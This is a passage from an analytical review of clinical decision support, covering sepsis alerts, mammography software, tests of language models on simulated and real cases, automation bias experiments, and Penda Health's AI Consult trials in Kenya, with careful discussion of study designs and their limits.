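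International sepsis guidelines advise against using qSOFA as the only screening tool because it misses many cases. It apparently reduced deaths anyway, which suggests that accuracy is not the main limit on what a sepsis alert can achieve. A trial of Epic's model also gives some support for this. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomised 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth, in Cleveland, so that staff, including a pharmacist, saw version 1's warnings for about half of them. Patients in that group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). Version 1 had done badly in Michigan, but even a mediocre warning may speed up treatment if a pharmacist receives it.

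The Johns Hopkins study of TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is better known and harder to interpret. The system uses machine learning to flag possible sepsis and asks a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. Their main analysis covered 6,877 sepsis patients whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when confirmation came later or not at all, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

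All of those patients were monitored by TREWS, so the comparison is between prompt and slow responses to the same system. Clinicians did not choose at random which alerts to answer quickly. A patient with an obvious infection may get a fast response and also be easier to treat. A slow response may mean that the ward was overwhelmed that night and all care was probably worse. Bias in the opposite direction is also possible, if staff rushed to the sickest patients. The team adjusted for severity of illness and other factors in the record, but not for how busy the nurses were, which was not recorded.

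Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Transforming sepsis management* that the study cannot establish cause and effect without a group of patients who did not have TREWS. They also relay the criticism that the analysis left out false alarms and patients who had received antibiotics before the alert. The system could only add work in those cases. The study is good evidence that responding quickly to a correct alert is associated with higher survival. It does not show how many people would have died at those hospitals without the software, although news reports often presented it as if it did. Suchi Saria, who led the research, also founded the company that sells the system.

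Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider that runs its own hospitals, found a better comparison group. Its Advance Alert Monitor predicts which ward patients are likely to deteriorate in the next 12 hours. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied 19 Californian hospitals as they adopted the system one after another. At hospitals that had not yet adopted it, the computer calculated each patient's risk score without showing it to anyone, so the team could compare patients who triggered an alert with patients who would have triggered one if the alerts had been on.

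Within 30 days, 15.8% of the alert group died, compared with 20.4% of the comparison group. Part of that gap reflected differences between the patients, and after adjustment the alert group's risk of death was 16% lower. Kaiser did not randomize the order in which its hospitals started using the alerts, and care may have been improving for other reasons. Still, this design addresses the main problem in the TREWS study, because the alert group's result includes patients whether staff responded quickly or slowly.

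Kaiser also kept the alerts away from ward staff. Specially trained nurses watched the scores from a remote centre, checked the patient's record and phoned a rapid response nurse at the hospital if they were concerned. That nurse assessed the patient and agreed a plan with the doctor. Duke ran Sepsis Watch in a similar way, but Kaiser measured what happened to the patients. It tested the whole service, so nobody knows how the same score would have performed as a pop-up.

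### Two generations of mammography software

In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. It marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again. In earlier studies, it had marked many cancers that radiologists had overlooked on old images. By 2002 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, was paying extra for each mammogram read this way. Most clinics eventually bought the software, although no trial had shown that it helped women.

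Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 43 American facilities, seven of which had introduced computer-aided detection software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, while the number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) made a similar comparison using more than 600,000 digital mammograms. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 with or without the software, and the team estimated its extra cost at over $400 million a year.

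The early studies showed that the program could mark cancers radiologists had missed. In a clinic, the radiologist also has to pick those marks out from all the others. If the software leaves two false marks on each woman's images and five women in 1,000 have cancer, the radiologist sees about 400 false marks for every cancer. Drug alerts had the same problem, and most radiologists learned to ignore the marks.

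In the MASAI trial, researchers in Sweden tested a newer AI system before its general adoption there. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read the small group with the highest scores, with suspicious areas marked. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. The false-alarm rate was only slightly higher with AI, at 1.5% compared with 1.4%, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do.

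Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more of them does not necessarily help more women. Interval cancers, which women discover between screenings, are a better measure. Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2026) counted 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial makes it unlikely that screening with AI missed appreciably more cancers, even though radiologists did far less work. It is not yet known whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

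The newer software is much more accurate, which must account for a good deal of the contrast, but it was also used differently. The American program added marks to every reading, whereas the Swedish one was used to select which mammograms a second radiologist would read. The MASAI results can't separate the effect of better accuracy from that of different use, and they may not carry over to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

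### What distinguished the successes

These cases suggest sending alerts to someone with time to check them, as Kaiser did, and not blocking urgent treatment. Both are sensible, but earlier recommendations of this kind have a poor record.

Kawamoto and colleagues identified four features associated with success. The system was computer-based, appeared automatically in the clinician's workflow, gave its advice when and where the decision was made, and recommended an action rather than only describing the patient. Of 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice. That figure may overstate how well the features predict success, because it comes from the same trials the team used to pick them.

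Roshanov and colleagues analysed more than twice as many trials and found that neither automatic advice nor advice at the moment of decision predicted success. Systems that displayed their advice inside the electronic record or ordering system were less likely to work than others, perhaps because clinicians saw so many other prompts there. David Lobach, a co-author of the 2005 review, wrote in *The road to effective clinical decision support* that "evidence on what constitutes effective decision support is sorely lacking".

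In 2010, Kwan's group reported larger gains at hospitals with long experience of building decision support software, but their 2020 review found no such link. The 2020 review did find larger gains in children's care and where few patients had already been getting the recommended treatment. Accounting for both factors barely reduced the unexplained variation in results.

In all three reviews, systems that required clinicians to give a reason for rejecting advice were more likely to succeed. Kwan and colleagues estimated the extra gain at 4.8 points, but they measured whether clinicians followed the advice, and the Pennsylvania trial shows that insisting can be harmful when the advice doesn't suit the patient. Roshanov and colleagues warn that some doctors may accept a recommendation just to avoid typing a reason.

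A better candidate is whether the alert leads to a treatment that is known to work and that patients would otherwise get late or not at all. Early antibiotics save lives in sepsis, but acute kidney injury has no equivalent treatment, which may be why fairly similar pop-ups had such different results in Saudi Arabia and Connecticut. This explanation is less likely than most to be hindsight, because Kwan and colleagues advised hospitals in 2020, before either trial had reported, to consider how strongly the recommended care was connected to patients' health. Still, having such a treatment is at best a necessary condition for an alert to help, since the software in Pittsburgh delayed drugs that transferred children needed and that were known to work.

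## Experiments with language models on simulated cases

Language models remove much of what kept the early expert systems out of hospitals. They can read the notes a doctor has already written, they cover all of medicine, and nobody has to write rules or disease profiles for them.

Language models also do well on test cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares four general-purpose models, a medical AI system called Doctorina, and physicians on 150 primary care cases, with scores from 0 to 100.

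| | Choice of tests | Initial treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 |

About 20% of the physicians' answers were rated poor or very poor, compared with about 5% of Opus's. Opus beat the physicians much more clearly than MYCIN beat the Stanford specialists. But INTERNIST-1 and Epic's first sepsis model also did well in their developers' tests, and language models make some mistakes that those programs could not make.

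### Invented facts, omissions and false premises

A language model can hallucinate, or produce information that isn't in the patient's record. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) checked GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Of these summaries, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% left out clinically relevant information. Most errors were minor. Their average potential for harm was 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three could have caused permanent harm or worse.

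Omissions may be the bigger danger, because a missing sentence gives the reader nothing to question. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, cite a test on 4,249 treatment decisions in which 76.6% of the models' errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. They use only other teams' results to argue that language models cannot yet safely triage patients without a clinician. The lead authors work for a company, Atman Labs, but declare no conflict of interest.

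Models also tend to treat false information in a prompt as true. In one experiment that Sivanathan and colleagues describe, researchers added a made-up laboratory result, physical sign or disease to the prompt, and the models built their reasoning on it in 50% to 82% of cases. In another, on 10,932 questions, adding a plausible falsehood cut average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Older programs also processed bad data as if it were correct, but a doctor may reasonably expect a program that can discuss the case to flag a fact that makes no sense.

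False information can also come from the patient. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* describes a simulation in which six models diagnosed 1,273 cases adapted from medical licensing questions. All six became markedly less accurate when the simulated patient gave a biased account, as someone with chest pain might do by insisting it was indigestion.

### Answers and versions that change

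A rule always gives the same output for the same input. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model may not, and that rewording the question can also change its answer. The primer recommends running each case several times. One good answer doesn't show how often the model will get the case right.

They also recommend testing a fixed version of the model, because suppliers update their models. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, the thyroid alert broke because one drug code changed in another system. When a supplier replaces a language model, all its answers may change at once, even though the hospital has edited nothing. The new version will probably be better on average, but it may be worse at a task the hospital relies on, and the hospital will not know unless it repeats the tests.

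### Why exam scores can mislead

Early claims about medical language models relied heavily on multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. McKinney and colleagues write that such tests measure factual recall more than usefulness in practice. If the questions were in the model's training text, the score may partly reflect memorization. Label leakage is also a risk, for example if the case file in a sepsis test mentions the antibiotics the patient later received.

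A language model's exam score can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how well the model works in practice. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an experiment by Andrew Bean and others with 1,298 members of the public. When given written medical scenarios directly, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants then acted out the scenarios and asked the models for help in their own words. They identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group without these models. The models often named the right condition during the conversation, but participants did not include it in their final answers.

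Using software to play the patient hides this problem. In the simulation with six models, accuracy changed by at most six percentage points when the models talked with an unbiased simulated patient instead of reading the whole case. Simulated patients don't leave out details or misread replies, as real people do, unless someone programs them to.

Researchers also choose cases that suit the test. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an AI agent that outperformed physicians on emergency cases. Its developers took the patients' histories from discharge summaries that clinicians had already written, and excluded cases with incomplete records. Like the exclusions in INTERNIST-1's test, these exclusions make the experiment easier to interpret, but hospitals also have to treat patients with incomplete records.

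Tests on real patients are still rare. Of 519 evaluations of language models in health care published up to early 2024, 5% used data from real patient care. A later review of 4,609 studies found 19 prospective randomised trials that used real-world data.

### Accuracy and safety on radiology questions

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, asked whether more accurate setups are also safer. They gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm or delay if a doctor acted on them, and the team called choosing one of these a high-risk error.

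Each model answered every question under six conditions. In the first, it had only the question. The second added a short explanation by a clinician who knew the answer, and the third added one distracting sentence to that explanation. The fourth supplied text from a single search of Radiopaedia, an online reference, and the fifth supplied a report from a multi-step search of the same site. In the sixth, the team filled the model's input with as much retrieved text as it could hold.

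The team also measured the model's confidence by asking each question repeatedly and checking how consistent the answers were. A high-risk error that the model repeated consistently counted as "dangerous overconfidence".

| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
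| Explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much text as possible | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The divergence in the paper's title appears when a multi-step search replaces the single search. Accuracy rose by about two points, but so did dangerous overconfidence, and high-risk errors rose slightly. In the other comparisons, accuracy and safety mostly rose or fell together. Between 40% and 47% of wrong answers were high-risk under every condition, so setups with fewer wrong answers usually had fewer dangerous ones too. The title therefore slightly overstates the findings.

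When given only the question, the models had an average consistency of 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors, so a hospital could not catch many dangerous answers by asking the same model twice. Asking different models would not solve the problem either. When Wind and colleagues combined models in groups of three, all three gave the same wrong answer to about 6% of questions. All 34 models got one question wrong, and 33 of them chose a high-risk option. Agreement among three models is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who reasoned independently, though a doctor would naturally find it reassuring.

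A hospital cannot reproduce the large gain from the clinician's explanation, because the clinician knew the answer when writing it. The gain shows that these models can use good information when they are given it. Finding that information was the hard part, and the two search methods recovered only a small share of the gain.

### Updating a judgement as the patient changes

A hospital patient's condition can change within hours, so a model that follows patients has to update its estimates. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested this on the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission, a model estimated the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within the next day. It made each later estimate twice, once from the current data alone and once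 with its previous assessment included.

The main model's estimate was worse in 46% of cases and better in 30% when it was given its previous assessment. All eight models in the study did worse on average with their earlier assessments than without them. Larger models did not consistently handle their earlier assessments better.

Zeng and Zhang tested how strongly an earlier estimate influenced the next one by making up the earlier figure and keeping the patient's data the same. Changing the made-up figure from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points. Some increase is defensible, since a doctor who hears that a colleague put the risk at 90% might wonder what the colleague had seen. But the model's real earlier assessments contained no such extra information, and they still did more harm than good. Warning the model that the earlier assessment might be wrong or outdated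 slightly reduced its influence but made the estimates less accurate.

The main model also gave more weight to signs of worsening than to signs of improvement. Strong signs of worsening raised its estimate by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by 26. This caution could protect some patients, but it could also keep recovering patients on a high-risk list, which staff would then learn to ignore, as they did with drug alerts.

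An important weakness of the study is that its main model predicted who would need a ventilator barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.54, even without its earlier assessments. All eight models were small, and a model that predicts well might also update well. Still, if a model's assessment goes into the patient's notes and the model is given those notes the next day, a mistake in the first assessment can influence the second.

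### Real emergency cases

The strongest result on real patients' records comes from a 2026 study in *Science*, which Sivanathan and colleagues summarise. OpenAI's o1 model and attending physicians diagnosed emergency department cases, and the judges did not know which answers were o1's. The model did better than the physicians at every stage measured, from triage onwards.

Sivanathan and colleagues object that the model was not significantly better at including the diagnoses a doctor must not miss, and that even at triage it relied on notes from clinicians who had already decided what to ask. The second objection is strong if the model is meant to replace the person who asks the questions, but much weaker for decision support, where a clinician still sees the patient first and writes the notes.

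One simulation has been cited as evidence of what happens when nobody asks for the missing parts of a patient's history. Researchers ran 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches and removed more and more of the history. With the full history, the models flagged 5.2% of cases as ones they could not yet decide. With only a fifth of it left, they still flagged just 13.8%. A sudden, severe headache can mean bleeding around the brain, so a model should be much more cautious when the history doesn't include how the pain began.

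Sivanathan and colleagues blame the way developers train language models, first to continue text and then to please users. Neither step teaches a model that a missed haemorrhage is worse than an unnecessary scan. That may explain the behaviour, but it doesn't show that it is hard to change. They cite a randomised study of 13,917 people in which models that interviewed users systematically before diagnosing did better than models that let the user lead. Developers could also reward models for asking about danger signs.

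OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 with stronger models, and Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, which Wind and colleagues included, also have successors. The exact error rates for these older models are therefore out of date. Both Wind and colleagues and Zeng and Zhang tested only models that hospitals can run on their own computers, not the leading commercial ones. Their results remain relevant because some hospitals will still choose such models to keep patients' data on site.

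### Doctors working with a model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues compared doctors, GPT-4 and the two together, the kind of comparison Miller had called for in 2002. Fifty doctors worked through up to six written cases each. Half of the doctors used GPT-4, and the other half used only their usual reference sources. The cases came from the collection that Berner and colleagues had used to test QMR and competing programs in 1994. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen them in training.

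Doctors who used GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone outscored both groups, scoring 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

The doctors may have seen good advice and kept to their own opinion, or they may not have received the same advice that the researchers got from GPT-4. The researchers gave the model the whole case with a carefully written prompt, whereas a doctor might have typed in one narrow question, as if using a search engine. Training in how to use the model would help more with the second problem than with the first.

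Later trials found more benefit. In a second trial by Goh's group, on treatment and other management decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than doctors without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that the gains may be larger when doctors receive training or when the software is built for collaboration. That study was somewhat closer to real practice, because the AI system made suggestions while the doctor was still interviewing the simulated patient. It also found signs that doctors relied on the system too much.

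### Deliberately wrong advice

If doctors learn to trust a model more, they will benefit more from its correct advice, but its errors will also do more harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of the harm from errors. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations, but for one of the two groups, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

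| | Error-free advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably even larger.

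The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether a flawed model is worse than none. That depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose that correct advice raises a doctor's score by 10 points compared with no advice, an invented figure, and that wrong advice leaves the doctor 28 points below a colleague with correct advice. Wrong advice then costs 18 points compared with no advice, and the model helps on average as long as its error rate is below

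10 / (10 + 18) ≈ 36%

Good current models are probably well below that on ordinary cases. But their errors may be concentrated in the hardest cases, as they were in Wind and colleagues' test. Doctors are most likely to want help with those cases and least able to spot a mistake in them.

Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

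A language model can write a persuasive explanation for almost any diagnosis, so having it explain its reasoning may not reduce automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations do not consistently reduce this bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

These experiments used far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, which could bias the results in either direction. Doctors who notice several mistakes in an hour will probably become suspicious, while doctors who have seen a hundred good answers in a row may stop checking. In one trial with real patients, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of specialists whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other specialists. That makes wholesale copying from the chatbot unlikely, but the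 comparison would not detect a few wrong suggestions that doctors had accepted.

### Checking AI-written discharge summaries

Doctors are supposed to correct any mistakes in an AI-written document before they sign it. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial that measured how well they did this with real patients in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

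The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were not simply signing them. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that had no support in the record. But they corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

The difference makes sense, because a statement about a test that never happened looks odd to the doctor who treated the child. A wrongly expanded abbreviation reads like ordinary medical text, so the doctor has to check the original notes to see the mistake. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate. Software could help by highlighting each expansion and showing the original abbreviation beside it.

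The trial's reviewers judged none of the errors in the final records to be serious. But with only 58 AI drafts, serious errors that occur in 1 in 20 documents could have been absent by chance. Families understood the AI-drafted documents about as well as the others.

The trial also casts doubt on error counts that depend on doctors noticing the errors. Stanford researchers tested AI-written hospital discharge summaries, which Stanford University (2026) describes as safe and associated with lower burnout. TechTarget reports that doctors flagged omissions in 25% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. The 2% hallucination figure is far below the 42% Kornblith found with GPT-4. Better software may explain much of the difference, but some of it may be due to how closely the reviewers checked.

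### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects decisions made with AI, but a doctor who relies on AI for months may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

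Critics pointed out that this was another before-and-after comparison. The centres performed far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the rate before the centres had it. AI is unlikely to have made doctors worse while they were using it, so this suggests the patients or the working conditions had changed. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose their skill.

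The study is therefore weak evidence that doctors lost skill, although the idea remains plausible. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then test all of them without it. The colonoscopy system only marked spots on a video, so the results may not apply to language models, which can also take over the reasoning. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that some hospitals are already adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement.

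### What simulated cases leave out

Each written case has a correct answer and enough information to reach it, but many primary care visits have neither. A patient's symptoms may go away before anyone finds a cause, and the right decision may be to wait a week. Scoring models on whether they name a disease may favour one that recommends tests for everything, because the score does not count the resulting false alarms, costs and side effects.

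The doctors are also volunteers. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a trial that recruited physicians through social media links over five days. Such doctors may be keener on AI than their colleagues. The researchers planned for 35 doctors in each group, enough to detect a 16-point difference in diagnostic performance. A trial of that size would probably miss a smaller difference, even one that could matter a great deal across a whole country.

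Simulations can underestimate the benefits too. A doctor with one interesting case and no interruptions is unlikely to forget a routine blood test, but a tired doctor at the end of a shift may well need a reminder. Time pressure also affects how carefully doctors check the advice. The doctors in Pakistan accepted many wrong answers even with an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and the doctors who used Brilliant Doctor in Pinggu had two to four minutes per patient.

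## Language models tested in working clinics

Much of the evidence on language models and real patients comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree and often have no doctor to consult. A large study published in 2025 found that officers made fewer errors when they had Penda's software, AI Consult. A second large study, published in 2026, found no clear improvement in how their patients did. A smaller study in Nigeria suggests one reason the two results could differ.

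### How AI Consult works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Penda's tool, from February 2024, in which an officer who wanted a second opinion clicked a button and chose what to ask about. Penda audited 100 of the responses and found none unsafe. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says this version had "limited uptake", but officers used it in about 60% of visits, which is high compared with most older systems. A bigger weakness than uptake was that officers often ignored correct advice. Officers who were confident in a wrong diagnosis also had no reason to click the button.

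The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. The health record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and drugs. Each time the officer fills in a field and moves on, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's instructions include Kenyan treatment guidelines, details of what Penda's clinics can offer, and examples of good responses. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the plan unchanged.

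OpenAI gives the example of a patient with tonsillitis whose blood count also showed anaemia. The officer had recorded only the tonsillitis. AI Consult flagged the anaemia, and the officer added it to the diagnosis.

Penda had to solve several of the workflow problems that defeated earlier systems. It first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it. Early versions gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that staff had no time to fill, and for missing blood pressure readings in children, which the clinics do not routinely take. Penda added the green tick because officers were waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

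Penda's staff also watched officers at every clinic and found that responses had become slow because many people were using the system at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also chose not to use reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models can do better on difficult medical questions, but Penda decided that their advice would arrive too late to be useful.

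### Fewer errors in the notes

For the 2025 study, Penda randomly gave AI Consult to about half of the officers at each of 15 clinics from the end of January to mid-April. The tool ran in silent mode for the rest. The study reports a main total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579.

Installing the software changed little at first. In the early weeks, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, even though only one group could see the alerts. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached officers individually, and showed them how their response to red alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

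To measure the quality of care, 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had AI Consult. Korom and colleagues report relative reductions in errors for the period after coaching began, together with the number of visits needed to avoid one error. These imply roughly the following error rates:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
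|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The raters still found treatment errors in about half of the visits with AI Consult, and in a third of those where it had ended with a green tick for treatment.

The raters often disagreed. On a scale where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement, pairs of doctors scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on whether a visit contained an error. Random disagreement would normally make a real difference harder to see, so it probably did not create the result. A shared preference for fuller notes could have done so, because by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other.

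Some of the improvement must have gone beyond the wording of the notes, because officers with AI Consult were less likely to prescribe the wrong drug, and a prescription is a real decision even if the rater only reads about it. The officers also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group that used it, but did not fall in the group without it.

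The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. If the tool caused all of the extra time, officers spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error they avoided, though they also avoided other kinds of errors in that time.

When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the questions. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those whom the raters thought had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

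Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and its reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. Two of the reports concerned deaths. In one, AI Consult had given several red alerts about a young adult with chest pain, but it was running in silent mode, so the officer could not see them. In the other, it had recommended oxygen for an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels. This was early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

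OpenAI paid for the study, chose the raters, took part in the analysis and reporting, and had employees among the authors. It also makes GPT-4o and advised Penda on developing AI Consult further. Blinding the raters protects against bias, but a company with so much to gain should not be the only source of evidence. The measured fall in treatment errors was larger, at 19% to 22%, when OpenAI's own models rather than doctors graded the notes. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because a language model had already prompted the officers to write notes that a language model would rate highly.

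### The randomised trial of patients' outcomes

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Several of the authors worked for Penda, but none worked for OpenAI.

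The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients. Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit without knowing which group each was in. Two Kenyan family doctors from a panel of six, also unaware of the group, then judged whether treatment had failed. Treatment counted as failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

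Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.55 to 1.08. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

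The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups drew their patients unevenly from the clinics. The trial randomised officers rather than clinics, and each clinic had only about six officers, so by chance some clinics had most of their officers in one group. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 8.6% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients from those clinics will look worse even if the software has no effect.

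An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, failures | 18 of 600 (3%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Clinic B, failures | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 7 of 700 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

The AI lowers the failure rate by a quarter at each clinic, but the AI group has more failures in total because 60% of its patients went to the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjustment largely removes the problem by comparing patients at the same clinic, so the adjusted figure is the better guide here, though it is still an estimate from fewer than 200 failures. Agweyu and colleagues also estimated the effect at each clinic, and it favoured AI Consult at 14 of 16. However, their method pulls each clinic's result towards the overall average, so this agreement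 is weaker evidence than it seems.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is adjusted, and the raw number of failures was slightly higher in the AI group. Reports that give only the raw percentages mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that the software made patients do slightly worse.

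### How many patients a better answer would take

The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Few of the older systems had come close to improving patients' health that much. If AI Consult really reduced the odds of failure by 23%, the failure rate would fall from 2% to about 1.5%. A new trial would need roughly 45,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, under the original trial's assumptions about dropout and the similarity of patients who see the same officer.

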